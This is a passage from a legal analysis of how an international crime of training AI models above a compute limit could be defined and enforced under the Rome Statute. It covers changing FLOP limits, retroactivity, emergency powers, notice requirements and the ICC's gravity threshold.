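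A committee of the Canadian Parliament long objected to regulations that incorporated outside texts as amended from time to time. It argued that, without express authority, this gave the power to make regulations to whoever amended the text. A 2015 law granted that authority, but provided that nobody may be convicted on the basis of an incorporated document that was not accessible at the time of the alleged offence. An AI article could include the same protection. It would also need to require public notice, because the UN sends its drug decisions to governments, not to the people who might break the law.

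**Foresight.** Defenders of an outside list can fairly argue that it would give developers more warning than general words. A developer would learn more from a named test with a pass mark than from the phrase "dangerously powerful AI", and specialists could correct an unclear entry before anyone is on trial. But a list can also contain vague entries, as it would if a commission adopted the American bill's phrase "deceiving humans".

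The European test would help here if drafters made the entry on the outside list an additional requirement. The prosecutor would then have to prove both that a system could break into networks, as the article requires, and that it had reached the listed score. If the commission lowered the score so far that harmless systems reached it, their developers still could not be convicted under the article. The trial would take longer, as it would with a similar condition in an annex, but the extra time is worth accepting when another body can change the list.

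The hardest premise to defend is that someone other than the Court's member states should have authority over the list. Those states have never let anyone else add to the definition of a crime. Experts know more about AI than diplomats do, but many of the best experts work for the companies that the list would restrict, or own shares in them. A commission of governments would avoid some of these conflicts of interest. But if it included the United States and China, which have not joined the Statute, they would vote on crimes for which their own citizens could rarely be tried.

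A defender can answer that member states would keep their authority by choosing the body and limiting its powers. National parliaments delegate in the same way, and nearly all the states in the European survey allow criminal law by reference. This answer is convincing for tests and counting rules but much weaker for new capabilities, because choosing which abilities to prohibit is most of the decision about what the crime should be. The delegation would also be harder to reverse, since member states would have to amend the Statute, whereas a parliament can take back a minister's power with an ordinary law.

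The temporary listing in *Touby* suggests a compromise. An expert body could add a test to the list for up to 18 months if it found an urgent danger and published its reasons. The entry would then lapse unless the Assembly, which normally meets every year, confirmed it by a two-thirds vote. The accused could ask the judges to decide whether the entry stayed within the article. This would still be much faster than an amendment, and no unelected body could make a lasting change alone.

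### States that oppose a change

A change to a list can bind a state that voted against it if the state accepted the procedure beforehand. In December 2020, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention. The decision changed the treaty for the 25 opponents and for well over a hundred parties that had no seat on the Commission. Because it relaxed the controls, the opponents could keep stricter laws of their own, but if the same majority had added a drug, they would have had to control it.

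States would find this harder to accept in the Rome Statute. Under Article 121(5), the Court may not try a new or amended crime committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. A state that opposed a new entry on the list could argue that it was really an amendment. The article would have to provide expressly that changes to the list are not amendments, and parliaments would have to understand that provision when they ratified it.

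The drafters could let a state opt out of a change to the list within 180 days. The 1971 drug convention allows a limited opt-out. In exceptional circumstances, a party may exempt a new substance from some of the usual controls, but not all of them. For AI, a full opt-out could defeat the purpose of the list, because a company can move a training run to another country's data centre without moving its staff. A narrower opt-out could protect only the objecting state's nationals. If France had accepted the change, a French executive would then remain liable even after renting chips in a country that had opted out.

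An individual's right to fair warning does not depend on how their government voted. An engineer may have read a new entry months before a training run, or may never have heard of it, whether their state supported or opposed the change.

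## Changing the list with fair notice and no retroactive effect

Fair warning is hardest to give to a developer whose training run is already under way when the list changes. Suppose a company plans a 120-day run that will use 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a constant rate. The run is lawful when it starts because the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. On day 60, when the company has used 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit falls to 10²⁴. The company passed the new limit on day 20, almost six weeks before it took effect.

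MIRI has proposed the lower limit. The higher one matches a proposed ban above 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists that ban in its comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements.

### Which article protects the company

Article 11 of the Statute limits the Court's jurisdiction to crimes committed after the Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002 or, for a state that joined later, after it joined. Article 24(1) rules out criminal responsibility for conduct before the Statute's entry into force. Read literally, neither article protects the company, because those dates passed long ago. Rastan and Badar (2021), in *Article 11 Jurisdiction ratione temporis*, point out that Article 11 does not deal with crimes that states add later. Article 22(1) does protect the company, because it requires the conduct to be a crime "at the time it takes place".

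So nobody can go to prison for the first 60 days of training. It is less clear whether training on day 61 is a crime, and whether the 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP already used count towards the new limit.

In 1998, States left open the similar question of whether the Statute covers acts that began before it took effect and continued afterwards. Lebanon wanted Article 11 to cover such acts. Negotiators also could not agree which verb Article 24 should use for conduct before the Statute took effect: "committed", "occurred", "commenced" or "completed". According to Rastan and Badar, the negotiators left out the verb so that the Court could decide.

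### Whether continuing the run is a crime

Some crimes continue after the first criminal act. In 2012 trial judges convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using child soldiers. They held that the crime of enlisting a child under 15 ends only when the child turns 15 or leaves the group. Rastan and Badar conclude that the Court could try a commander who recruited a child before the Statute took effect and kept the child in the group afterwards.

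Other crimes end at once, even if their effects last. The tribunal for Rwanda could try only crimes committed in 1994, but its trial judges treated newspaper articles and radio broadcasts from before and during that year as one continuing incitement to genocide. The appeal judges reversed this in 2007. They held that incitement is complete as soon as someone publishes or broadcasts the words, although judges may use earlier broadcasts as evidence of context or intent.

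Whether a new limit applies to a training run already under way could depend on the verb that defines the crime. If the crime is "exceeding" the limit, the defence can argue that the company exceeded it only once, on day 20, when doing so was lawful. If the crime is "training a model whose total computation is above the limit", every element is present again on day 61, as in Lubanga's case, and the earlier computation counts only as a fact about the model.

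The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the Convention* (2024) describes a ruling that gives this second wording some support. In *Achour v. France* (2006), a new law had lengthened the period in which an earlier conviction could make someone a repeat offender. The judges accepted its use against Achour, whose first conviction predated the law, because he committed the new offence after the law took effect. The comparison is imperfect, since Achour's earlier conduct, unlike the company's, was a crime. But both Achour and the company could have avoided punishment by obeying the law after it changed.

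If the company finishes the run, the prosecutor does not need to count the earlier computation. The second half alone uses 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the new limit, and passes 10²⁴ on about day 79. The dispute over the earlier computation matters for the 19 days before that, and for runs that are nearly finished when the limit changes. If the limit had dropped on day 105, the last 15 days would have used only about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and a conviction would have required counting computation that was lawful at the time.

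A prosecutor might instead treat the whole run as one continuing offence and seek punishment for all 120 days. European judges have allowed this only where the earlier acts were already crimes. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), Czech courts had convicted a man of abusing a person in his household, an offence created in June 2004, and the conviction also covered assaults before that date. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because those assaults were already punishable under the old law and treating them as part of one offence did not lead to a heavier sentence.

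Estonian courts used the same reasoning in *Veeber v Estonia (No 2)* (2003) against a man accused of arranging for a company to avoid tax. Under the earlier law, they could not have convicted him unless the authorities had first dealt with him administratively. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The AI company is in a stronger position than Veeber because its first 60 days of training were lawful. An ICC sentence should therefore reflect only the training after the change.

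The chief executive could not avoid responsibility by arguing that they approved the run on day 1. Rastan and Badar think that a leader who gave an order before the Statute took effect could be responsible for crimes others committed under that order afterwards, if it still stood. The same reasoning would apply to an approval still in place on day 60, provided the executive knew the training was continuing.

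### Grace periods

A grace period delays the date on which the new limit takes effect. How much it helps depends on what the article counts.

| What the article counts | Crime begins with no grace period | With 30 days | With 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computation that went into the model | Day 60 | Day 90 | Never |
| Only computation after the limit takes effect | About day 79 | About day 109 | Never |
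| Only computation after that date, with an allowance of 10²³ FLOP | About day 62 | About day 92 | Never |
| Only runs that start after that date | Never | Never | Never |

The allowance in the third row is the limit that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets on further training of models that predate the agreement. A drafter could extend this rule to later changes in the limit. The extended rule would be easy to apply and would not rely on any of the company's conduct that was lawful at the time.

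The principle of legality requires much less notice than a company would want. People must be able to learn of the change and stop before they commit a crime, and engineers can save a copy of a half-trained model and stop a run within hours. A grace period of a week would therefore probably satisfy Article 22(1) even if the company lost two months of work, though whether anyone should compensate it is a separate question. No grace period, however long, would allow the Court to punish the first 60 days of the run.

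Long grace periods also undermine the new limit. With 180 days' notice, a company could start and finish an entire 120-day run. Even with 30 days, the company in the example could double its chips and finish by day 90. States could apply the new limit to new runs a few days after publishing it, and let an existing run continue for longer only if the company had declared the run's size beforehand and did not speed it up. MIRI's draft would provide the necessary records because it requires a report before any run above 10²² FLOP begins, with an estimate of the run's total FLOP.

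### When the limit rises again

Suppose the company ignores the new limit and finishes the run on day 120, and the Prosecutor charges its chief executive. Two years later, before final judgment, states raise the limit back to 10²⁵ FLOP, under which the run would be lawful.

Under Article 24(2), if there is "a change in the law applicable to a given case" before final judgment, judges must apply whichever law is more favourable to the accused. If the limit is part of the applicable law, they must acquit.

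The European Convention on Human Rights does not expressly give defendants the benefit of a later, more lenient criminal law, but the European Court of Human Rights held in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009) that Article 7 implies this rule. The court reasoned that a penalty should not be imposed if the state now considers it excessive, and it has since applied the rule to changes in the definition of an offence. A note by the Court of Justice of the European Union describes the rule as an essential principle in the vast majority of the member states it studied, with constitutional status in Portugal and France. States with such constitutions would be reluctant to accept an AI crime that ignored the rule.

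*Part 3 General Principles of Criminal Law*, a commentary on Article 24, warns that it can be hard to tell which law is more favourable. Suppose states raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP but also begin to count the computation used to generate training text. If the company used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that, its total is now 1.03 × 10²⁵, and the chief executive is guilty under both versions. European judges compare the two laws as they apply to the particular case, so the higher limit alone would not help. The defence would want to combine the new limit with the old counting rule, but Article 24(2) does not specify whether it may.

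### Whether a changed number is a change of law

A prosecutor could reply that only a technical fact changed, because the law had always required companies to obey whatever limit was in force.

*Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) is the best authority for this argument. Danish law made it a crime to enter or stay in certain conflict zones without permission, and secondary legislation identified the zones. Tommy Mørck Jensen went to one in the al-Raqqa area of Syria. The authorities had lifted the ban by the time the courts decided his case, because the situation there had changed, but the Danish Supreme Court still convicted him in August 2019.

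In the *Case of Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022), the applicant complained that he should have benefited when Denmark lifted its travel ban, but the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. Denmark had lifted the ban only because Syria had become safer by 2019. The court distinguished the case from *Scoppola* because this outside circumstance was irrelevant to his guilt for travelling there earlier.

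For AI, the outcome under this ruling would depend on why states raised the limit. If they did so because data centres had become much better at preventing the theft of dangerous models, the case would resemble Mørck Jensen's, since the chief executive's run took place without that protection. But if research had shown that models of that size were never dangerous, states would have changed their minds about the conduct itself, and the reasoning in *Scoppola* would apply. Judges could not tell these cases apart if a hundred governments voted for different reasons, so the body that changes the limit should have to publish its reasons.

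An accused person at the International Criminal Court would have a better argument than Mørck Jensen had. He relied on a rule that judges had read into the Convention, whereas Article 24(2) expressly covers any change in the applicable law. Article 21 includes the Statute and the Elements of Crimes in that law, so changing a limit in an annex or in the Elements would change the law on any ordinary reading.

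The prosecutor's argument is more plausible when another body keeps the list, but it is still hard to defend. The prosecutor must treat the list as part of the written law that defines the crime in order to convict anyone, but would then be treating the same list as a mere fact once it changes in the accused's favour. The rule on ambiguity in Article 22(2) would not settle the matter, because it applies to the definition of a crime and not to Article 24.

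#### A saving clause

A saving clause keeps an offence punishable after the law has changed. One would be useful here because a trial can last for years, and without it a powerful state could try to free an executive by persuading others to raise the limit for a month. The limit might also lapse by accident because a meeting was late. In *Ruban v. Ukraine* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let a man benefit from a three-month gap between the abolition of the death penalty and the introduction of life imprisonment, partly because the gap was unintentional, but Article 24(2) has no exception for accidents.

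A saving clause could well conflict with Article 24(2). That provision lacks the opening words of Article 30, "Unless otherwise provided", so a saving clause in the Elements or an outside list would give way to the Statute. A saving clause in the new article would rank equally with Article 24(2), and judges could treat it as a specific exception, but they would still have to apply it consistently with human rights.

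Drafters could reduce the conflict by defining the crime as training above "the limit in force on the day of the training". A later change would not alter the limit that applied on that day. Some judges might see this as only a saving clause worded differently, so the article should also let the accused benefit from a higher limit whenever states raised it because they had overestimated the danger. The remaining exception would then be about as narrow as the one in *Mørck Jensen*.

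### Emergency changes under the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft lets one official, the Director-General of its technical body, immediately change FLOP thresholds, the number of chips that people may keep outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". A change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, bases its plan on MIRI's draft.

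The power has a sensible purpose. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer design cut the computation needed to train a language model by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size could come with little warning, and a run just below 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that previously needed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the thirty days that governments might need to agree on a lower limit, the company in the example could do another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

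MIRI wrote the Director-General's emergency power for a treaty between states. If the Rome Statute used the same limit to define a crime, the Director-General could make a lawful training run criminal within hours. This might comply with the words of Article 22(1), since the new limit would be in force when the later training took place. But the emergency clause does not require anyone to publish the change before it takes effect, so the engineers could not have foreseen it. A court that follows the European test of accessible and foreseeable law should acquit them. One official would also have created the crime without a vote by any government.

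The more favourable law rule would make such a crime nearly useless anyway. No trial would finish within thirty days, so if the Council refused to confirm the change, the old limit would return before the verdict and the accused would ask to be judged under it. The prosecutor would have to argue that the Council refused only because the emergency had passed, but the refusal might equally mean that the Director-General had been wrong.

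States could instead make emergency limits binding at once, but make breaching them a crime only after the Council confirms them. Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit on day 60, while a company is training a model that would exceed it. Governments must make the company stop, and inspectors can check that it does. MIRI's draft provides for monitoring at data centres and possibly for devices that switch chips off remotely. If the Council confirms the limit on day 90 and publishes it, training above it becomes a crime a few days later. If the Council refuses, the company can resume from its saved copy after a month's delay.

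This option works only if inspectors can stop the run. A company that hid its chips could train throughout the thirty days without committing an international crime, and that might be long enough to build something dangerous. The article could cover this case by making it a crime to continue a large run after receiving a written order to stop. The definition of that crime would not change when the limit did, and the order would give the recipient notice. The article would need to specify who may issue an order, on what grounds and for how long, and judges should be able to review any order. With those restrictions, the offence would be a better response to an emergency than an unannounced change to the definition of a crime.

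### Publication and what the accused must know

To decide whether a criminal law was accessible, the European Court of Human Rights checks whether the authorities had made it public. According to its guide, however, it has accepted convictions for war crimes under international rules that had not been officially published. That reasoning would not help with a FLOP limit, because nobody could know without a notice that the limit had just been lowered.

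Chief Judge Easterbrook's opinion in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) shows what can happen when officials do not publish part of a list. In 2007 Doli Syarief Pulungan tried to send 100 Leupold Mark 4 CQ/T riflescopes to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He was accused of breaking the law against exporting items on the United States Munitions List without a licence. The list did not name that model. It covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and State Department officials had decided that the model qualified but had not published their decision.

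The statute barred courts from reviewing a designation made "in regulation". The trial judge, Crabb, therefore told the jury to accept the officials' decision, although their own witness could not explain what the specifications were, as *Seventh Circuit on ITAR* (2009) recounts. In an earlier ruling, Crabb (2008) had compared the reasons for listing the scope to the reasons for banning cocaine, which are no defence for a drug dealer. The jury convicted Pulungan, and he was sentenced to four years.

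The appeal court reversed the conviction. Easterbrook explained that if the published regulation had named this model, Pulungan could not have disputed the listing, and the jury would have had to decide only whether his scopes were that model. An unpublished decision did not have the same force. According to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly That Particular Riflescope Was Manufactured* (2009), the judges conceded that listing every such scope might be a "fool's errand". But the government still had to prove that Pulungan knew this model met military specifications, and it had not done so.

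A published FLOP limit is like a regulation that names the scope, because a court only has to decide whether the run exceeded the limit. General entries such as "systems able to attack computer networks" are riskier. If a treaty body privately decided that a certain model met that description, a prosecutor should not be able to present the decision to the judges as conclusive. The prosecutor would have to prove what the model could do and that the accused knew it.

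Pulungan also won because the government had not proved he knew he needed a licence. The government conceded that a conviction required this knowledge, and tried to prove it from his lies to business associates. But he had lied because he thought he was breaking an arms embargo that did not exist, as Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) explains. AI companies routinely hide training runs from competitors, so secrecy alone would be similarly weak evidence that an executive knew about a new limit.

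The International Criminal Court would be less willing to excuse ignorance of the law. The American statute punished only those who acted "willfully", whereas Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires awareness of the relevant circumstances. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, but a mistake about whether conduct is a crime normally is not. Pulungan would therefore have had a defence at the Court if he had not known how the scopes were made, but probably not if he had known this and been unaware only that he needed a licence.

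For the training run, these articles probably require the accused to know the facts, such as how much compute the run would use, but not the legal limit. An engineer who believed the run would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP made a mistake of fact and is not guilty. A colleague who knew it would use 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP but thought the limit was still 10²⁵ made a mistake of law and could be convicted. The defence could answer that being "above the limit" is itself a circumstance that the accused must know about. Article 32 allows this argument because it excuses a mistake of law that negates the mental element of the crime.

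The drafters should state in the article whether the accused must have known the exact limit. Requiring proof of that knowledge in every case would reward executives who avoided reading notices, but never requiring it would be too harsh on a junior engineer whose work was lawful when the run began. For a run that spans a change, the prosecutor could have to prove that the accused knew the limit had fallen or had received a personally addressed notice of the change. For runs that start later, publication should be enough. If companies had to report large runs in advance, the treaty body would already know where to send most of the notices. A company that had failed to report its run could not complain that it received no notice. Its engineers might not have known about that failure, so the prosecutor should be excused from proving knowledge or notice only for those who did.

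## Which cases would be grave enough for the Court

Even with a clear limit and fair notice, the crime would cover some cases that seem too minor for the Court. An engineer whose training run passed the limit by 1% would be guilty, as would an executive who hid a run at fifty times the limit. The Rome Statute has ways of keeping minor cases out of the Court, but gravity appears in several of its provisions, with different effects.

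### Where the Statute requires gravity

Under the definition of aggression, a use of force is criminal only if its character, gravity and scale make it a "manifest violation" of the United Nations Charter. The prosecutor must prove this at trial like any other element, so judges would presumably acquit a leader whose troops only fired a few shots across a border. The accused must have known the facts that made the violation manifest, but the Elements of Crimes do not require them to have concluded that it was manifest in law.

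Under Article 8(1) of the Statute, the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes applies "in particular" to large-scale crimes and to those that follow a plan or policy. DeGuzman (2013), in *The International Criminal Court's Gravity Jurisprudence at Ten*, calls this an optional threshold. The Court can still try a soldier who murders one prisoner on his own initiative. Copying Article 8(1)'s wording would do little to limit an AI crime to grave cases, because almost every large training run follows a plan that somebody approved.

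Gravity is also a condition of admissibility, which determines whether the Court may hear a case within its jurisdiction. Under Article 17(1)(d), judges must turn away a case that is "not of sufficient gravity to justify further action by the Court". The Prosecutor must consider the same question under Article 53 before opening an investigation.

| Provision | Who applies it | When | If the case is not grave enough |
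|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of aggression | Judges | When they review the charges and at the verdict | There is no crime |
| Article 8(1) on war crimes | Mainly the Prosecutor | When choosing cases | Nothing follows automatically |
| Articles 17 and 53 | The Prosecutor, then judges | Before an investigation and until the trial starts | The Court does not hear the case, but a national court may |

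How much control judges have over the Prosecutor's view depends on how the matter reached the Court. A Prosecutor who wants to investigate without a referral needs permission from the judges, who check gravity before giving it. If a member state or the Security Council referred the matter and the Prosecutor refuses to investigate, whoever made the referral can ask judges to review the refusal. Once there is a named suspect, the suspect or a state with jurisdiction can challenge admissibility, and the judges can raise the question themselves.

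### How serious a case has to be

In February 2006, pre-trial judges set a high threshold when considering arrest warrants for Lubanga and another Congolese militia leader, Bosco Ntaganda. By DeGuzman's account, they required conduct that was systematic or large-scale, and said they would take into account the "social alarm" it had caused. The suspect also had to be one of the most senior leaders and one of those most responsible. The judges issued a warrant for Lubanga but refused one for Ntaganda because they thought he was not senior enough.

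The appeal judges rejected the whole test in July 2006. Requiring large-scale or systematic conduct would have blurred the line between war crimes and crimes against humanity, which already have a similar requirement. The judges thought "social alarm" was too subjective. They also thought that trying only the top leaders would weaken deterrence, because everyone below them would be beyond the Court's reach. The Court issued a warrant for Ntaganda, and in 2019 it convicted him on 18 counts and sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

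The next important case, the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Bahar Idriss Abu Garda* (2010), concerned an attack that killed 12 peacekeepers at an African Union base in Haskanita, Darfur, in September 2007. Prosecutors accused Abu Garda, a rebel commander, of taking part. The pre-trial judges found the case grave enough despite the small number of deaths. They considered the nature, manner and impact of the attack, and borrowed factors from the Court's sentencing rules, such as the extent of the damage. The peacekeepers had suspended and then reduced their work in the area, which left many civilians without protection. But in the same decision, the judges refused to send Abu Garda to trial because the evidence against him was too weak.

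Jacobs (2010), in a blog post, objected that the consequences of a crime are always grave for its direct victims, so this part of the reasoning could not exclude any case. He also doubted that the attack had caused the loss of protection, since the peacekeepers' withdrawal was someone else's strategic decision. Both objections seem right, and the causation objection would be much more serious for AI, where several people's decisions might come between a training run and any harm.

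The ICC Appeals Chamber gave its fullest account of the gravity threshold in *The Prosecutor v. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud* (2020). Al Hassan had worked for the Islamic Police, which armed groups set up when they controlled Timbuktu in 2012. He argued that he had been a minor administrator and that his case did not belong in an international court. But prosecutors alleged that he had flogged three people himself and given orders to other members of the force. The appeal judges unanimously allowed the case to go ahead.

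The Al Hassan judges reasoned that states had already limited the Statute to very serious crimes, so any case of such a crime is in principle grave enough. The threshold excludes only "rather unusual cases" of marginal gravity. Judges must weigh all the relevant facts together, and the number of victims alone cannot decide whether a case is grave enough. A case can meet the threshold even if the suspect's contribution to the crime was not essential, because the Statute also punishes people who merely assist.

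The judges also traced the gravity threshold to the early 1990s, when drafters were considering a court that could try a wider range of treaty crimes, possibly including drug offences, and worried that minor cases would overwhelm it. States later cut the list of crimes, which left little need for the gravity threshold. A low compute threshold would revive that worry, because it would create a technical offence that many companies could commit.

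### Ten deaths on the Mavi Marmara

Prosecutors have applied a stricter standard than judges. On 31 May 2010, Israeli soldiers boarded a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza, and ten people died as a result of the boarding of one ship, the *Mavi Marmara*. The Comoros, where the ship was registered, referred the raid to the Court in 2013. The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, accepted there was a reasonable basis to believe soldiers had committed war crimes, but decided in 2014 that no case arising from the raid would be grave enough.

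Judges asked the Prosecutor to reconsider in 2015. She reached the same conclusion in 2017 and, after further rulings against her, again in 2019. In the ICC's *Decision on the ‘Application for Judicial Review’* (2020), the pre-trial judges found that she had still not genuinely reconsidered. She had argued that the Court has a selective mandate and cannot address every allegation. The judges replied that the gravity threshold exists to exclude marginal cases and does not oblige the Court to choose the most serious ones.

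The judges also accused the Prosecutor of inconsistency. Abu Garda's case involved 12 deaths, and Al Mahdi's, over the mausoleums in Timbuktu, involved only damage to buildings. The flotilla case involved 10 alleged killings and 50 to 55 serious injuries. She had said comparisons between cases were rarely helpful, but the judges warned that applying the threshold unevenly would expose the Court to accusations of double standards.

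The pre-trial judges nevertheless let the Prosecutor's refusal stand. The Appeals Chamber had ruled in 2019 that judges may tell the Prosecutor which factors to consider but not how much weight to give them, and the pre-trial judges were no longer sure what they could order her to do.

DeGuzman predicted in 2013 that the gravity threshold would play only a minor role in deciding which cases the Court hears. That was right about cases the Prosecutor wants to bring, such as Al Hassan's, where the judges rejected his argument that the case was not grave enough. But a Prosecutor who does not want to investigate can cite insufficient gravity as the reason, and judges may be unable to prevent it. For an AI crime, one official's opinion about the danger of AI could therefore largely determine whether anyone enforced the ban.

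In December 2025 the Prosecutor's office issued a policy on crimes committed using computers, which gives some idea of its priorities. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) calls it the first major response of its kind by an international prosecuting authority. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* points out that the policy does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. Altiorem's *Draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes under the Rome Statute*, a summary of the March 2025 consultation draft, reports that gravity remains a central criterion. The draft's examples include cyber attacks on critical infrastructure that kill or injure people. The policy could matter if somebody used an AI system to commit one of the four existing crimes, but building the system would still not be a crime.

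### A training run that hurts nobody

In the 2020 flotilla decision, the ICC judges grouped the gravity factors from earlier cases under scale, nature, manner and impact. To apply these to AI, suppose a company secretly trains a model with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the limit is 10²⁴, and keeps it on its own computers. Inspectors find the model six months later, before anyone has been hurt.

| Factor | What judges have considered | The secret run |
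|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of victims, area affected, duration and intensity | No victims, one data centre, a few months |
| Nature | Type of crime, human rights violated | A new crime, and no obvious violation of anyone's rights |
| Manner | Means, cruelty, discrimination, vulnerable victims, a plan or policy | Planned in detail and hidden from inspectors |
| Impact | Harm to victims and their families, extent of damage, wider effects | None so far |

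The defence would argue that a crime without a victim is the clearest example of marginal gravity. The prosecutor could answer with the Al Hassan judgment. If states had added the crime to the Statute, they would have decided that it was one of the most serious crimes of international concern, knowing that it did not require a victim. An interpretation of gravity that excluded every case without a victim would undo most of what they had agreed.

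The prosecutor should win this argument, at least for a run well above the limit. But the same reasoning would also apply to a run 1% above the limit, so judges still need a way to tell harmless violations from dangerous ones.

### Counting risk as gravity

One way to measure gravity is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. If a training run had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. On this view, whether the disaster happened is mostly a matter of luck, and two executives who took the same risk deserve the same treatment.

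Irreversibility makes the argument stronger. A gravity threshold that required actual victims would exclude the worst danger, human extinction, because no court would survive to try the case. Smaller accidents can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

The ICC's Abu Garda decision also gives some support for counting danger toward gravity. The judges treated the civilians' loss of protection as a grave effect of the attack on the peacekeepers, without finding that anyone had later harmed those civilians. But the peacekeepers had by then reduced their work, whereas in the example of the secret run, nothing outside the company has changed.

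Multiplying the probability of extinction by the world's population would be useless in court. The Abu Garda attack killed 12 people, and a training run would have the same expected number of deaths if its chance of causing extinction were about one in 670 million. Nobody can show that the chance is lower than that for any large model, so every case would count as grave enough. The result also depends almost entirely on the choice of expert. If one witness puts the probability at 1% and another at one in 100 million, the expected number of deaths is 80 million by the first estimate and 80 by the second.

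It is also unclear which risk to count. If twenty companies already had lawful models of the same size, trained before the ban, one more might add very little danger. An executive who broke the ban could make that argument, and it would become stronger as more companies did the same.

The effect of this uncertainty depends on the stage of the case. To open an investigation, the Prosecutor needs only a "reasonable basis to believe" that the requirements are met, which the ICC judges called the lowest standard of evidence in the Statute. They said that unclear facts and conflicting accounts are reasons to investigate. Disagreement between experts about a model's danger would therefore be a reason to investigate. At trial, the same disagreement would lead to an acquittal if the danger were part of the crime's definition.

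Judges hearing a later challenge to gravity would not test the prosecutor's claims much either. In Al Hassan's case, the judges assessed gravity from the facts alleged in the charges, before trial. That works reasonably well for floggings, because the trial will show whether they happened. But a prosecutor could get a case past the gravity threshold by claiming that a model might have ended civilization, and the judges might never examine that claim at trial if the crime's definition required only a training run above the limit.

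Judges would do better to look at facts that made harm more or less likely, without trying to calculate a probability. They could ask whether the company connected the model to the internet, whether an employee could have copied it onto a portable drive, and whether it had attacked other computers during testing and, if so, whether anyone continued. A witness can answer these questions from records. In the example, the company kept the model on its own machines, which counts in its favour, but deleting the model before inspectors arrived would have counted for more.

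The defence might object that judges were counting danger twice, once as the reason the conduct is a crime and again to show that the case was grave. ICC judges rejected this kind of objection in Al Hassan. The defendant argued that the attack on civilians was already an element of crimes against humanity and should not also count towards gravity, but the judges replied that nothing in the Statute prevents them from considering the same facts for different purposes.

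### Existing crimes without a victim

People can already be liable under the Statute without having harmed anyone. Under Article 25, a person is liable for attempting a crime if they begin to carry it out by taking a substantial step, but it fails for reasons outside their control. Abu Garda faced a charge of attempting to kill eight peacekeepers who survived. A person who voluntarily and completely gives up the attempt is not liable for it, which supports treating a company leniently if it stops a training run and deletes the model on its own initiative.

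Incitement to genocide is closer to an AI crime, because it is complete once the words are public, even if nobody acts on them. The law punishes the speaker for creating a danger. ICC judges noted that the war crime of attacking peacekeepers also requires no harmful result, so rebels who fired at a base and missed could be guilty of the completed crime.

The definition of the crime of aggression covers "planning" and "preparation", but the Elements of Crimes also require that the act of aggression took place. A president who signed an invasion plan but lost an election before using it would not be guilty of the completed crime. States have therefore been more cautious about punishing preparation for war than the definition's wording suggests.

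In all these cases the accused wanted something terrible to happen, or at least meant to attack someone. Most AI developers want their models to be useful and hope nothing goes wrong. Judges may consider the degree of intent, a sentencing factor, when they assess gravity, so a developer who exceeded a limit with good intentions would look less culpable than a broadcaster who called for genocide. A prosecutor would have to offset this with evidence about how the developer behaved.

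### Size, secrecy, defiance and seniority

The size of a training run is the easiest indicator of gravity to measure. It should be measured relative to the legal limit, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times too large under one proposed limit and exactly at the limit under another. A large excess makes an honest counting error unlikely and suggests that the developer gained something from breaking the rule. Size is weaker evidence of danger, since some huge runs are harmless. Judges should use it to exclude trivial violations, but require other evidence before treating a case as especially grave.

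In the flotilla dispute, the Court's judges considered whether soldiers had tried to hide their crimes, because concealment might suggest a plan or policy. The Prosecutor had answered that the alleged concealment was equally consistent with unplanned crimes. For AI, ordinary commercial secrecy is weak evidence of a plan, but false reports to inspectors or chips in an undeclared building would be much better evidence. They show that the people involved knew they had something to hide, and they prevent governments from stopping a dangerous training run in time.

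Defying an order to stop is probably the best indicator of gravity. An executive who has received a written order knows that the authorities object to this particular run, and can't plausibly blame a confusing counting rule. The order also gives the executive a chance to avoid any crime by switching off the chips. But not every case of defiance would be grave. A company might continue for an afternoon because its lawyers thought the order had named the wrong data centre.

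A suspect's seniority is of limited use in judging whether a case is grave enough. The ICC's appeal judges refused in 2006 to limit the Court to senior leaders, and in the flotilla case ICC judges said that those most responsible for a crime may hold any rank. At an AI company, an engineer who disables the monitoring equipment may do more to make a secret run possible than a director who never asks about it. Judges should therefore ask who could have stopped the run and who took steps to hide it.

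States that want to exempt junior staff entirely can do so in the definition of the crime. The crime of aggression applies only to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. An AI crime could likewise apply only to people with effective control over whether a training run goes ahead. Junior engineers would then know before starting work that the crime did not apply to them, instead of relying on a prosecutor to find their case too minor.

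### Why gravity cannot repair a vague definition

Diplomats might be tempted to agree on a broad crime and rely on the gravity threshold to limit it. Negotiators did something similar in 1998. DeGuzman explains that some states wanted a court with a wide reach and others wanted one for atrocities on the scale of the Holocaust. The Statute left "gravity" undefined, so each side could hope its own view would prevail.

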